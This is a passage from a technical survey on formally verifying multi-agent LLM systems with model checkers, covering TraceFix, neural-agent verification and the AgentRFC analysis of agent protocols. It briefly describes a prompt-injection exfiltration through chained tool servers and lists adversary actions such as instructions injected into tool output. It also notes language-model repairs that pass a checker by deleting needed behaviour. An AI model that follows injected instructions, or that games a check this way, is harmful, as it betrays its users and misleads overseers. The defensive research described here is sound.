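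In the experiments, Z3 usually slowed down sharply after 10 to 15 steps when it had to show that no violation existed. The slowdown was worst when many transitions were possible at once, because the solver then had to rule out every order. The ring is easier for the solver because only one or two processes can act at any moment. Agents that can all act at any time probably resemble the harder cases, so for such systems Apalache is likely to be more useful for finding short failures than for showing that long runs are safe.

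Konnov's newer timings show the same difference. He checked Ben-Or's consensus algorithm, in which replicas try to agree on a value even though some are faulty. With six replicas and one fault, it took 18 hours 53 minutes to show that no disagreement occurs within 18 steps. With two faults, more than the algorithm was configured to tolerate, Apalache found a disagreement after ten steps in 11 minutes 39 seconds.

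Apalache can also pick the order of transitions at random and leave only the data to the solver. Ten such searches in parallel found the same disagreement in 18 seconds. In *Interactive symbolic testing with TLA+, Apalache, and LLMs*, Konnov (2026) reports that this mode finds bugs faster and searches deeper than full bounded checking. He has since used such searches to test running software. But a random search that finds nothing doesn't prove there are no violations.

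### Runs that loop back on themselves

A finite formula can describe the infinite run that violates a liveness property if the last state leads back to an earlier one. The system can then go round the loop forever. To look for a violation of "$q$ eventually happens", Biere and colleagues keep the first two parts of the formula and replace the last:

$$I(s_0) \;\land\; \bigwedge_{i=0}^{k-1} R(s_i, s_{i+1}) \;\land\; \bigvee_{l=0}^{k} R(s_k, s_l) \;\land\; \bigwedge_{i=0}^{k} \neg q(s_i).$$

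The new parts require a transition from $s_k$ back to some state on the path, and require $q$ to be false in every state on that path. Their example is a three-bit register that should be empty after three shifts because each shift brings in a 0, but a bug brings in a 1 instead. The solver finds a register full of ones, which every shift leaves unchanged.

Agents can also get stuck in a loop. Suppose a purchasing agent keeps asking a reviewer for approval, and the reviewer keeps asking the purchasing agent for a cost estimate. If neither request changes anything else, the system returns to an earlier state and the purchase never happens. But if the specification counts the requests, no state repeats and the search finds no loop. To find it, the engineer has to leave the counter out or let it stop at a maximum.

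In a finite-state system, every violated liveness property has a looping counterexample, although it may be longer than $k$. *Extending Apalache to Symbolically Reason about Temporal Properties of TLA+* (Offtermatt, Kukovec and Konnov, 2022) describes how Apalache searches for such a counterexample by encoding it as an invariant violation. Apalache guesses where the loop begins, stores a copy of that state, and later checks whether the current state matches the copy. Further variables store predictions of whether the desired event will happen, and Apalache discards any run in which a prediction turns out wrong.

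A traffic light model with two variables needs ten variables to check the property "the light eventually turns green" and 16 to check "every request is eventually followed by green". Offtermatt and colleagues found that the extra variables caused almost no slowdown, although the number of symbolic transitions doubled. The depth limit covers both the steps leading to the loop and the loop itself. Apalache didn't yet support fairness conditions in 2022, so they proposed rewriting those conditions before the search.

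### Limiting forced switches instead of steps

A depth limit works poorly when agents take many small steps, because a fault may need only one badly timed interruption but lie hundreds of steps into the run. Musuvathi and Qadeer instead limit the number of forced switches, in which the scheduler interrupts a thread (one of a program's concurrent strands of execution) that could still continue. A run can still have any number of steps and any number of voluntary switches, which happen when a thread has finished or has to wait.

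One forced switch is enough to expose the overspend. A checks, the scheduler switches to B, B checks and pays, and then A pays. The switch back to A is voluntary because B has finished. Of the six possible orders, two have no forced switches and are safe, two have one forced switch, and two have two. One forced switch is also enough with three agents and a price of 5. A buys its item, B checks, C checks and pays, and then B pays, which takes *spent* to 15.

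The search first covers every run without a forced switch, then every run with one, and so on. When it reaches a point where another thread could interrupt, it saves that interruption for the next round. The first failure it finds therefore has as few forced switches as possible. If it completes the round for $c$ forced switches without finding a failure, any remaining failure needs at least $c + 1$.

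Suppose there are $n$ threads, each taking at most $k$ steps, of which at most $b$ may have to wait. The number of runs with $c$ forced switches is then at most

$$\binom{nk}{c}\,(nb + c)!.$$

The search chooses $c$ forced switches from at most $nk$ possible points. These and the voluntary switches divide the run into at most $nb + c$ uninterrupted stretches, which can be ordered in at most $(nb+c)!$ ways. For threads that never wait, $b$ is 1, because finishing counts as a wait. Three such threads of ten steps each have about 5.6 trillion interleavings, but at most 52,200 with exactly two forced switches.

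For fixed $c$, $n$ and $b$, the limit grows only polynomially with the number of steps. Qadeer and Rehof (2005) had already given a related algorithm for programs with true-or-false variables. It decides whether a program can fail within $k$ uninterrupted stretches of execution, in time polynomial in the program's size and exponential in $k$.

Musuvathi and Qadeer tested their method on five real programs. Their results list 16 bugs, although a caption gives the total as 14. Three bugs needed no forced switch, seven needed one, five needed two and one needed three. In Microsoft's data-processing system Dryad, one thread could delete a communication channel while another was still using it. Exposing this bug took one forced and six voluntary switches, and an ordinary depth-first search had not found it after a couple of hours.

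The nine previously unknown bugs are weak evidence that most bugs need few switches, because a search that starts with few switches will find such bugs first. The other seven are better evidence because the programs' developers already considered them subtle, and all seven appeared within three forced switches. In the four programs small enough to search completely, runs with at most eight forced switches covered more than 90% of the states.

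These were ordinary multithreaded programs, and agent systems may differ. There, a forced switch usually means that one agent acts while another is still generating its answer. Because generation is slow, this can happen many times in one run, but the simplest version of a fault may still need only one overlap. An engineer can add the same limit on forced switches to a bounded formula by counting them in an extra variable.

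### Putting the neural network in the model

Unlike the specifications so far, *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) models how agents make decisions by including the neural network that controls each one. At every step, each network takes in an observation and its own memory, and produces an action and an updated memory. The environment then moves to one of several possible next states. All agents act at once, so the search doesn't cover different orders of their actions, but it does cover different starting positions and disturbances such as wind.

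The method relies on the networks being piecewise linear. Their units typically compute $\max(0, x)$, which is either 0 or $x$, so a yes-or-no variable and a few linear inequalities can describe each unit exactly. The environment must be piecewise linear too. Hosseini and colleagues approximated the physics in their experiments with straight-line segments, so their results hold for that approximation and not necessarily for the original physics.

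To save time, their software first calculates a range for every value and carries the ranges forward. This is fast but can greatly overestimate what is possible. In a small example, the ranges allow an output as high as 3 after three steps, although the true output is always 0. If the ranges don't settle the question, the software uses an exact solver. The ranges still help the solver, because they often show that a unit can only be in one of its two modes.

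Checking a property over a fixed number of steps is decidable, meaning that some procedure always gives the right answer. Hosseini and colleagues prove that the problem without a step limit is undecidable, so no procedure can answer correctly for every system and property. They offer three partial procedures, each of which may return "unknown":

- Unrolling the first $k$ steps can prove that something eventually happens, or show that a condition doesn't always hold.
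- Searching for a loop can show that something may never happen.
- Finding an inductive invariant, a set of states that includes every starting state and that no step leaves, can prove that a condition always holds.

The third procedure proved in under 12 seconds that a network with two layers of 16 units keeps a pole balanced on a cart indefinitely. For a network with a single layer of 32 units, two of the four checks exceeded the limit of 10,000 seconds.

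The largest network, for landing a spacecraft, had two layers of 32 units. Checking the spacecraft's tilt after ten steps took seven to nine minutes, compared with 23 to 37 minutes for the best earlier method. That is closer to a fourfold improvement, though the paper describes it as about an order of magnitude. The multi-agent experiments had two or four agents, each with two layers of eight units, and covered up to nine steps. Verification time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

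If its layers have the standard form, the spacecraft network has roughly 3,400 adjustable weights. A language model with a trillion weights has almost 300 million times as many. It also runs its whole network once for each token, or piece of a word, so a 500-token answer takes 500 successive passes before the agent makes any tool calls. The properties are also harder to state. Hosseini and colleagues can express "the tilt stays below this angle" as a linear inequality, but no comparable inequality expresses "the agent understood the refund policy".

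## Using counterexamples to repair coordination between agents

In TraceFix, Xia and colleagues use a language model to work out fixes from counterexamples, which is usually an engineer's job. The system turns a task described in English into instructions for a team of agents. Before the agents run, TLC searches their coordination protocol, the rules for who sends which message and who holds which lock, for faults. The language model rewrites the protocol whenever TLC finds one.

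### From a task description to running agents

The language model first writes a topology, which lists the agents, the resources they share and the channels between them. A resource is either a lock, which only one agent can hold at a time, or a counter for a limited supply such as laboratory samples. Each channel runs in one direction, delivers messages in order and accepts only a fixed set of message labels. A validator rejects obvious mistakes, such as a channel to an undeclared agent, before TLC runs.

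Next, the model writes one PlusCal process per agent, specifying when the agent sends or receives messages and takes or releases locks. An agent's decisions, such as whether to accept a draft, are `either`/`or` branches.

TLC then searches the combined processes for violations of four main requirements:

- two agents never hold the same lock;
- until every agent has finished, at least one can move;
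- no agent finishes while it still holds a lock;
- once all agents have finished, every channel is empty.

If TLC finds a violation, the language model receives the counterexample, the topology and the PlusCal code, and edits the code. This repeats until TLC finds no more violations. TraceFix then copies each agent's process word for word into that agent's system prompt, the standing instructions it works under.

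While the agents run, a monitor rejects any message or lock operation that uses a channel, lock or label outside the topology, but it doesn't check the order of steps. In one task, a developer agent held the lock on the code repository and waited for the build server, while a test-running agent held the build server and waited for the repository. TLC found this circular wait, and the repair limits each agent to one of the two locks. But both locks are still in the topology, so the monitor would probably not stop a developer agent that ignored its prompt and took both.

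### A 97-step deadlock

In Task 3H, seven agents produce a long survey paper. Four researchers each write a section, a data analyst makes their figures, a reviewer accepts each section or sends it back, and an editor assembles the paper. The topology also has six locks and 17 channels.

TLC found a deadlock in the first version, with a counterexample of 97 steps. Most of the steps are routine, and the fault comes down to these:

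1. The analyst answers one data request from each researcher and stops.
2. The reviewer sends researcher D's section back for revision.
3. D sends the analyst a new data request and waits for the figures.
4. The reviewer waits for D's new draft, and the editor waits for the reviewer's approval.

The analyst will never read D's second request, so three agents wait forever. The protocol finishes normally if the reviewer accepts every first draft, so a few test runs could easily miss the fault.

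The first repair changes when the analyst stops. In outline:

```
Before:  repeat four times:
             wait for a data request, then send the figures
         stop

After:   repeat until all four researchers are marked as finished:
             wait for a message from any researcher
             if it asks for figures, send them
             if it reports that the researcher is done, mark that researcher
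         stop
```

The reviewer had a similar fault, because it stopped after a fixed number of approvals. The second repair makes the reviewer track each researcher separately and wait for an explicit `review_done` message. TLC then searched 7.7 million states in 45 seconds and found no violation.

Xia and colleagues say that repairs change only the PlusCal code, not the topology. But the monitor rejects undeclared labels, so either the topology already included `review_done` or someone had to add it.

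### How often the protocols needed repair

The benchmark has 48 tasks, covering 16 scenarios at three levels of difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6 designed the protocols. Of these, 30 passed TLC's check at the first attempt, including 14 of the 16 for easy tasks but only 4 of the 16 for hard ones. The other 18 passed after one to four repairs.

Deadlocks caused 20 of the 29 repair attempts. Five followed search timeouts, three followed PlusCal syntax errors, and one followed a message being left in a channel. Timeouts and syntax errors produce no counterexample, so counterexamples guided at most 21 of the attempts.

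Six of the deadlocks were like the one in task 3H, where an agent at the centre of the workflow stopped too early. Another seven came from the way the language model used `either`/`or`. Suppose a reviewer can receive either a draft or a withdrawal. In the faulty version, the reviewer first chooses which message to wait for. If it chooses the withdrawal and the researcher sends a draft, the reviewer waits forever. The repair merges choosing and receiving into one step, so the reviewer takes whichever message arrives. Some of these seven may be faults only in the specification, because a real agent that can listen on all its channels at once doesn't have to choose first.

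All nine tasks that used only locks passed at the first attempt. The well-known solution is to make every agent take locks in the same fixed order, and language models reproduce it reliably. Agents can sometimes follow such a rule without model checking. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested agents on the dining philosophers problem, in which each agent needs two forks to eat and shares each fork with a neighbour. With five agents acting simultaneously, Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked in 90% of episodes under the default prompt. When the prompt told half the agents to take the right fork first and the other half the left, it deadlocked in none of 20 episodes. A checker is therefore likely to be more useful for protocols with many messages and retries, where no standard rule exists.

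Half the searches took less than a second, and none took more than a minute. Xia and colleagues conclude that checking time doesn't follow the number of states, but the three slowest searches were all among the five largest.

Xia and colleagues wrote the benchmark themselves and chose settings where agents must share locks and exchange messages. The task descriptions name the participants, resources and channels, so the language model mainly has to work out the order of events. The pass rates could be lower on tasks that other people write, and Xia and colleagues encourage others to try.

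### Running the protocols

A protocol that passes TLC helps only if the agents follow it. Xia and colleagues compared four ways of running the tasks:

- **Topology-monitored:** agents get the prompts and the monitor described above.
- **Mediator-enforced:** a mediator carries out every lock and message operation for the agents, so they can't depart from the protocol.
- **Prompt-only:** agents get the same tools and prompts based on the protocol, but nothing checks their operations against the topology.
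- **Chat-only:** agents coordinate in a shared chat room, without locks or channels.

Each task ran with zero, one or two injected faults, such as a failed tool call, and three times at each level. With two language models, that makes 3,456 runs. The results for the stronger model, gpt-5-mini, cover 432 runs per row:

| Runtime | Runs ending in deadlock or livelock | Runs meeting every objective | Average share of objectives met | Tool calls that found a resource in use |
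|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator-enforced | 4.5% | 44.7% | 78.4% | 1.9% |
| Topology-monitored | 8.8% | 81.5% | 89.4% | 3.2% |
| Prompt-only | 21.1% | 69.7% | 86.2% | 7.3% |
| Chat-only | 32.6% | 29.3% | 75.0% | 61.2% |

In a livelock, agents keep acting but make no progress.

The mediator had the fewest deadlocks but completed just over half as many runs as the monitor. When a tool failed unexpectedly, agents under the mediator could not adapt, so they often met most of their objectives but stalled on the last few. The table shows that the mediator did better than the monitor on both deadlocks and resource conflicts, which contradicts the claim on Xia and colleagues' project page that topology monitoring matches or exceeds the other runtimes on all metrics.

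The fairest comparison for the monitor is with the prompt-only runtime, because both use prompts based on the protocol. The rate of deadlock or livelock was 21.1% with prompts alone and 8.8% with the monitor. The monitor rejected 1,354 operations over its 432 runs, or about three per run, so agents regularly strayed from their instructions.

When Xia and colleagues switched to the weaker gpt-5-nano, average completion fell by about 15 points in the monitored and mediated runtimes and by 30 to 36 points in the other two. They credit the verified protocol with preventing half the loss. But prompt-only agents also had instructions from the protocol and still declined sharply, so the difference is better evidence for enforcing the protocol than for the protocol alone. Stronger models that deviate from the protocol less often may also gain less from a monitor.

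Xia and colleagues attribute the remaining 8.8% of stuck runs to agents taking steps out of order, and they suggest that the monitor should also track each agent's position in its process. This could prevent many of the deadlocks but not every livelock. TLC never checked for livelock, so agents could follow a verified protocol exactly and still keep acting without making progress.

In the cost comparison, the monitored team's main advantage over a single agent that does all the work in sequence is speed. The single agent took about 304 seconds and cost about 10 cents per run, while the team took 93 seconds and cost 19 cents. Designing and checking a protocol added about ten minutes and $4.33, once for each task. Xia and colleagues note that the single agent lacks the team's formal guarantees, but it hardly needs them because it has no other agents to deadlock with.

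### Whether the counterexamples helped

The four-way comparison has no runtime with an unrepaired protocol, so it doesn't measure the effect of repair. Xia and colleagues tested this separately on 15 tasks. For each task, they ran one protocol that had failed TLC and one that had passed, both with the monitor and gpt-5-mini. Runs with deadlock or livelock fell from 42 of 135 (31.1%) to 19 of 135 (14.1%), and average completion rose from 72.6% to 82.1%.

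This is the best evidence in the paper that checking a protocol helps the agents that use it. The difference was smallest without injected faults, as one would expect if the repairs mainly fix what happens after a setback. The benefit for a typical task is probably smaller, though, because 30 of the 48 protocols needed no repair.

Task 6H, the case that Xia and colleagues examine most closely, is less convincing. It has a circular wait between the repository and the build server. With two injected faults, the repaired protocol met 100% of its objectives and the unrepaired one met 70.8%. But neither version deadlocked in any of its nine runs, so these runs don't show that removing the circular wait caused the improvement.

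The paired test also has no control for revision itself. The passing protocols had received extra rounds of editing as well as counterexamples, and a language model might have improved them if it had simply been told to try again. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, ran such a control on a different problem. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 65 questions about what a dialysis machine must do in a given situation, and the solver Z3 checked each answer against the machine's safety requirements. The model had up to five chances to repair a rejected answer, and only the feedback varied:

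| Feedback after a rejected answer | Accepted at first attempt | Accepted in the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 55.4% |
| A general message that the answer was wrong | 53.8% | 58.5% |
| The violated requirements | 46.2% | 80.0% |
| The violated requirements and a counterexample | 46.2% | 98.5% |

Retrying alone achieved very little, while a concrete counterexample helped a lot, even when the model already knew which requirements it had violated. The same probably holds for protocols, but each counterexample in this experiment is a single situation. A 97-step trace is harder to interpret, and a change that fixes one order of steps can break another.

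The experiment may also count incomplete answers as successes. Z3 accepts any answer that the requirements imply, so if the answer format allows omissions, a model could get a rejected answer accepted by leaving out the disputed action, even when the machine must perform it.

### The test of queue limits

By default, TraceFix limits each channel to three waiting messages. To test whether this limit makes the search miss faults, Xia and colleagues repeated the search on five hard tasks with limits of 3, 5 and 7, allowing 300 seconds per search. Four tasks passed at every limit. The searches on the fifth, a manufacturing task called 11H, timed out at all three limits.

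How much the four passes prove depends on how TLC applies the limit. Xia and colleagues describe it as an invariant, so with a limit of 3, TLC reports a violation if a fourth message can ever enter a channel. If so, the pass at 3 already proves that no channel ever holds more than three messages. Raising the limit to 5 or 7 can't add any states, so the repeated searches had to pass.

However, Xia and colleagues also report fixing some timeouts by lowering the limit, which wouldn't work if the limit were an invariant. A lower limit would either hold, leaving TLC with the same states to search, or fail and produce a counterexample. Lowering the limit makes a complete search smaller only if TLC skips states with longer queues or the specification makes senders wait when a queue is full. If either is true, the passes at 5 and 7 are evidence for those four tasks, but a pass at a low limit shows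 less than the paper claims.

The timeout on 11H is more revealing, because Xia and colleagues list that protocol, with 775,000 states, among the verified ones and report that each took less than a minute to check. Yet TLC couldn't finish 11H in five minutes at the default limit. The successful check must have used a lower limit or a simpler version of the protocol, so the 48 tasks reported as passing did not necessarily all pass under the same conditions.

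Xia and colleagues describe the five tasks as the hard ones with the densest channels, but they left out 7H, a document-writing task with 24 channels, while none of the five has more than 21.

### Repairs that remove needed behaviour

The language model could have fixed the deadlock in task 3H more easily by deleting the reviewer's option to ask for a revision. D would then never have needed new figures, which would have removed the deadlock, but the reviewer would have had to accept every section, however bad. The actual repair kept the revisions, but TLC would have passed either version.

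Some repairs in TraceFix removed behaviour. After timeouts, the language model sometimes simplified how agents retry in the specification, while the running agents kept the original retries, so TLC did not check some of what the agents could do. Xia and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call it semantic drift. Simplifying retries is particularly risky because retries caused the six deadlocks in which an agent stopped too early. In the paired test, one task repaired after a timeout showed no benefit and another only a moderate one, whereas the tasks repaired after a deadlock improved clearly.

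Older program-repair tools have the same weakness. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020) points out that just deleting the faulty instruction can make a program pass every test without correctly fixing it.

A protocol in which every agent stops immediately meets all four of TraceFix's requirements, because no agent holds a lock, every channel is empty and all agents have finished. Alur, Raghothaman and colleagues (2015) warned about such trivial solutions in *Automatic Completion of Distributed Protocols with Symmetry*. In their method, a designer leaves some conditions in a protocol blank and a solver proposes ways to fill them. A model checker tests each proposal, and every counterexample becomes a constraint on later ones. They found that the resulting protocols were typically useless unless the checker also required progress, so they included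 liveness properties.

Real agents can also avoid deadlock without getting anything done. A second study of the dining philosophers, *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), scored agents mainly on avoiding deadlock, with a smaller bonus for meals. With five agents, Mistral-Small 24B scored 0.827, close to the best score of 0.866, although none of its agents ate a meal in 30 episodes.

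Xia and colleagues left out liveness because a reviewer may legitimately reject drafts forever, so requiring every run to finish would rule out correct protocols. A narrower requirement avoids this objection:

$$\mathbf{F}\,accepted \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,published$$

The requirement "if the reviewer sooner or later accepts all the sections, the editor sooner or later publishes the paper" catches an editor who stops too early. But the protocol in which everyone stops immediately still passes, because the reviewer never accepts anything and the requirement never applies.

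A property holds vacuously if it holds only because its condition never arises. *LASA* (2025) gives the example of "every request is eventually granted" in a system where nobody makes a request. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), Beer and colleagues published an efficient way to detect this problem in 2001, and commercial model checkers now routinely look for it. *TLA-Prover* (2026), which trains a language model to write TLA+, deals with a related problem in which an invariant can pass because it is true of any system. The training uses mutation tests, which introduce deliberate faults, to deny credit to such invariants.

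A vacuity check would catch the protocol in which everyone stops, but it could miss the one without revisions. There the reviewer accepts every section and the editor publishes the paper, so the property holds for a normal reason. To catch the missing revisions, the engineer can give TLC a claim that ought to be false:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg(revised \land published)$$

TLC can test whether a repair still allows revised papers to be published by checking the invariant "The editor never publishes a paper that has gone through a revision." A counterexample shows that such a paper is still possible, and TLC can stop at the first one. If TLC completes the search without finding one, the repair has removed something the task needs. The check requires an extra variable to record that a revision took place.

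Another safeguard is to restrict what a repair may change. The tool in *Curriculum proof repair with learned counterexamples* (2026) repairs failed proofs about programs and rejects any repair that alters the program or the user's specification. TraceFix could protect its four requirements in the same way, but not the protocol, because that is what it has to repair. The system in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) allows changes to the specification and keeps a rewrite only if it passes an acceptance check, but that check can't prove the rewrite has the intended meaning.

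Comparing a changed requirement with the original can catch faults that a consistency check misses. Hall and Eiers put a fault into each of 64 requirements for the dialysis machine, one at a time. One original requirement was to disconnect the patient and sound an alarm if the dialysis fluid fell below 33°C, and the faulty version required the opposite. None of the faults made the requirements contradict one another, so a consistency check found none of them. A solver that compared each faulty requirement with the original detected 63.

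For a protocol, such a comparison would also flag every intended change, and somebody would have to decide which changes are acceptable. *ModelWisdom* (2026), which also uses a language model to repair specifications that fail TLC, keeps a history of every repair attempt that a person can review. But its automatic mode stops when TLC finds no more errors or it reaches a limit on repairs. To tell a real repair from a deletion, the engineer has to decide beforehand what the agents must still be able to do. For task 3H, it could be enough to require that a researcher can revise a section and still see it published.

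## Checking systems built from several specifications

TraceFix can check all the agents of a team together because one language model writes the whole protocol. Developers build many other agent systems by connecting a working agent to a tool server or to someone else's agent. The combined system may break an invariant even if each part satisfies it alone.

### How a consent rule gets lost

Suppose a payment assistant may pay only while the user's consent is in force. The invariant is that *breach* stays false, as with the approval rule earlier, but here *breach* records a payment without consent. The user can give or withdraw consent at any time. The assistant checks for consent and pays in a single step, so the invariant holds.

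A worker agent carries out tasks from a queue. Its specification has no consent rule, so it makes any payment it finds there. If an engineer checks the worker alone, starting with an empty queue, no task ever arrives, so the worker never pays and the same invariant holds.

The developer now lets the assistant delegate payments by putting them in the worker's queue. The consent rule covers paying but not delegating, so the checker finds a two-step violation in which the assistant delegates a payment and the worker makes it.

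The invariant held for the assistant because no other component could pay from the account. It held for the worker because the queue stayed empty, and the worker's designer may have expected others to ask the user first. Neither specification states these assumptions, and connecting the two components makes them false.

One repair is to have the assistant check for consent before it delegates. This rules out the two-step violation, but the combined system also has new interleavings, including one in which the user consents, the assistant checks and delegates, the user withdraws consent, and the worker then pays. Delegation has split the check and the payment, which used to be one step, so the worker has to check for consent in the same step as it pays.

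*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure that Snyk Labs reported. An agent fetches a web page through one tool server. Hidden text on the page leads the agent to read a local file through a second server and send the contents out through the first. Each tool call is valid on its own, and neither server is responsible for the rule that text from the web must not authorise reading a private file.

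### What each part assumes and promises

An engineer could check the worker in surroundings that may put anything in its queue. The worker would fail at once, even if it would be safe in the system it was built for. Assume-guarantee reasoning avoids this by stating what each part needs from its surroundings. Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, worked out the rules for TLA+'s underlying logic. They pair an assumption $E$ about the surroundings with a guarantee $M$ about the component:

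$$E \stackrel{+}{\triangleright} M$$

For every $n$, if the component's surroundings satisfy the assumption $E$ through step $n$, the component must satisfy the guarantee $M$ through step $n+1$.

The more obvious form is plain implication, "if $E$ always holds, $M$ always holds", which Abadi and Lamport used in earlier work. It would let the worker pay without consent today if somebody put a forbidden task in its queue tomorrow. A real program would have to predict the future to exploit this loophole, but closing it simplifies the rules for combining parts.

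When every property is a safety property and nothing outside the system interferes, their Composition Theorem reduces to this:

$$\text{if } M_1 \land \cdots \land M_n \Rightarrow E_i \text{ for every } i, \text{ then } \bigwedge_{i} (E_i \stackrel{+}{\triangleright} M_i) \Rightarrow M_1 \land \cdots \land M_n.$$

If the guarantees together imply every assumption, all the guarantees hold without further conditions. They hold at the first step because there is no earlier step at which an assumption could have failed. If they have held at every step so far, so have the assumptions, and therefore the guarantees also hold at the next step.

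When the parts' guarantees depend on each other in a circle, reasoning from them is sound only for some properties. Abadi and Lamport illustrate this circularity with two variables, $c$ and $d$, that both start at 0. One process keeps copying $d$ into $c$, and the other keeps copying $c$ into $d$. The first can guarantee that $c$ is always 0 if $d$ is, and the second can guarantee the reverse. Together they keep both variables at 0, because the first process to change its variable would break its guarantee while its assumption still held.

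If "eventually becomes 1" replaces "is always 0", each process still meets its specification, since it will copy a 1 if the other produces one, but neither ever produces a 1. The same happens with two agents that are each specified to send a report after receiving the other's. Such a failure doesn't occur at any particular step, so no process is the first to violate its guarantee. The theorem therefore needs assumptions that are safety properties.

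In the payment example, the assistant can promise to delegate only with consent, and the worker assumes that consent is in force when it pays. The promise doesn't imply the assumption, because the user may withdraw consent between delegation and payment. An engineer can find this gap by comparing the two statements, without searching the combined system.

The same reasoning helps when an engineer splits a coarse step into finer ones. Abadi and Lamport take two processes that find the greatest common divisor of $a$ and $b$ by repeatedly subtracting the smaller number from the larger. In a finer version, the first process copies $b$, then uses the copy to decide whether to subtract. This is unsafe by itself because $b$ may change after the copy, much as an agent's view of memory goes out of date. The finer version is safe if $b$ changes only while $b$ is larger than $a$, because the copy is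 then also larger than $a$ and the first process doesn't subtract. The coarse version of the second process guarantees this condition, so the engineer can verify each fine process separately, without analysing the two fine processes together.

Even careful specifications can fail to combine correctly. Two queues in series should behave like one longer queue, but Abadi and Lamport found that the combined formulas also allowed both queues to change their outputs in the same step. A specification of a single queue that takes one step at a time forbids this, so they had to add a condition that different components' outputs never change simultaneously.

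There is little record of practical use. Abadi and Lamport had applied the Composition Theorem only to toy examples, although a related theorem for splitting up a known system had helped to verify a multiplier circuit. Lamport titled a later paper *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder*. Searching the whole system with a model checker, when possible, is usually less work than inventing a good assumption for every part. Stating assumptions is most useful when the parts belong to different organisations or when the joint search is too large.

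A team that controls every agent can instead generate the agents' programs from one global workflow, as Bollig and colleagues do. If the workflow puts a payment after an approval, the generated programs keep that order. This doesn't help with existing protocols that different groups wrote independently.

### AgentRFC: from documents to models

Agent protocols describe most of their assumptions and guarantees in prose. AgentRFC (Zheng and Zhang, March 2026) turns the documents of five protocols into TLA+ models. Two of the five are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and Agent-to-Agent (A2A), which connects agents to each other. The others are ANP, the Agent Communication Protocol, and the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents.

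The first step is to collect the official texts, schemas, examples and reference software. Normative text takes precedence over schemas, and schemas over software. The next step is to extract each clause that affects behaviour or trust and record its location, whom it binds, whether it is ambiguous, and whether it uses "must", "should" or "may". For MCP, eight documents yielded 37 clauses.

The clauses then become typed records, each with an actor, a trigger, conditions and effects, and software compiles the records into TLA+. It labels each action as one of three kinds:

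- **Protocol actions** are steps that the documents allow, such as opening a session.
- **Environment actions** are events without malice, such as an expiring credential or a network error.
- **Adversary actions** are attacks, such as putting instructions into a tool's output, forging a list of capabilities or passing on more authority than an agent received.

These labels make a counterexample easier to interpret. If it contains no adversary action, ordinary use alone can break the property. In the follow-up by Zheng and colleagues, for instance, one session opens and closes normally, but its credential stays valid.

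TLC checks the models against 11 principles, each in a separate run. Eight concern security: verifiable identity, proof of capabilities, limits on delegation, protection of prompts, explicit consent, complete audit records, safe defaults and revocation of credentials. The other three require well-formed messages, a complete session lifecycle and safety when protocols are combined.

Some of the formulas are poor matches for their principles. The audit rule requires at least as many log entries as messages:

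$$audit\_count \ge msg\_count.$$

It passes if one message has two entries and another has none. The delegation rule requires that whatever agent $A$ delegates to agent $B$ belong to $A$'s original capabilities:

$$delegation[A][B] \subseteq original\_caps[A].$$

Suppose a manager lets a travel agent book flights and pass that permission on to a booking agent. The travel agent didn't have the permission originally, so the formula as printed is violated even though the manager agreed.

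TLC found 33 violations across the five protocols. Not all 55 combinations of protocol and principle were checked, because some principles don't apply to some protocols. The follow-up, which uses a tool called AgentThread and updated models, lists all 55, with 35 failures, ten passes and ten that were inapplicable or unchecked. Consent, audit records, credential handling and safe defaults fail in all five protocols.

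Zheng and Zhang also ran 42 tests on the reference software of two protocols and on official example servers. Some tests replay a counterexample as real calls, and others inspect the source code for a missing safeguard. Forty-two is the number of tests, not of confirmed faults. In the larger follow-up of 80 tests, Zheng and colleagues confirmed 12 of the 35 failures in software, and the other 23 are based only on the specifications.

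### Protocols joined by a bridge

Combining protocols is risky when they make different assumptions about trust. *A2ABreak* (2026) explains that MCP treats tool servers as subordinates controlled by the host program, whereas A2A treats other agents as independent peers whose internal state is hidden. A rule that depends on controlling the tool can therefore fail when a peer takes over the task. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) finds similar mismatches in authentication and validation across four protocols, and recommends that any layer connecting protocols carry identity, capabilities and the origin of data from one to the other.

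Zheng and Zhang built five combined models. Each joins two protocol models, or two copies of one, through a bridge, a program that passes data or tasks between them. The combinations are:

1. a tool protocol and a delegation protocol;
2. a chain of tool servers;
3. a tool protocol and a capability protocol;
4. a delegation protocol and a capability protocol;
5. two groups of agents that delegate to each other.

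The combined models have 21 invariants, and 20 fail. They cover, for example, whether a compromised bridge lets agents in the second protocol gain authority, whether credentials leak across it, and whether at least one side records what it does. All five invariants for chained tool servers fail. The only invariant of the 21 that holds is about keeping the two groups of agents separate, and it is true by construction.

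Zheng and Zhang say that analysing the protocols individually could not have revealed any of the 20 violations, but this is doubtful because the protocols have faults of their own. One invariant requires that if the bridge is compromised, no agent in the second protocol exceeds its original authority. But the delegation protocol by itself lets agents pass on too much authority. A run in which this happens while the bridge is compromised breaks the invariant, even if the bridge did not contribute to it.

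A better test would first add the missing rules to each protocol, confirm that each passes alone, and then combine them. Any failures would then be like the one in the payment example, where both parts satisfied the invariant before they were combined.

The share of failures also depends on which invariants the researchers choose. In the follow-up, 20 of the 29 invariants for the same five combinations fail, or 69%. AgentRFC also has 20 failures, but they make up 95% of its invariants. The follow-up's longer list includes checks that a bridge does not exceed its stated rights, for example by creating credentials. With three more combinations included, 30 of 43 invariants fail. Zheng and colleagues exclude another 40 checks, all of which passed, because those checks test only whether the models are well formed.

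The follow-up also defines which data each bridge may read, write or use, so a counterexample shows which of these rights made the failure possible. This is useful because none of the protocols studied specifies who must enforce rules across a bridge, so two vendors can each blame the other for the failure.

### Sorting the counterexamples

A counterexample from a model built from prose may reveal a security fault or a mistake in the model. AgentRFC sorts them into five classes. The examples in the last column apply these to the payment assistant:

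| Class | Source of the fault | Payment example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification fault | The document permits the unsafe run | The document lets an agent delegate a payment without consent |
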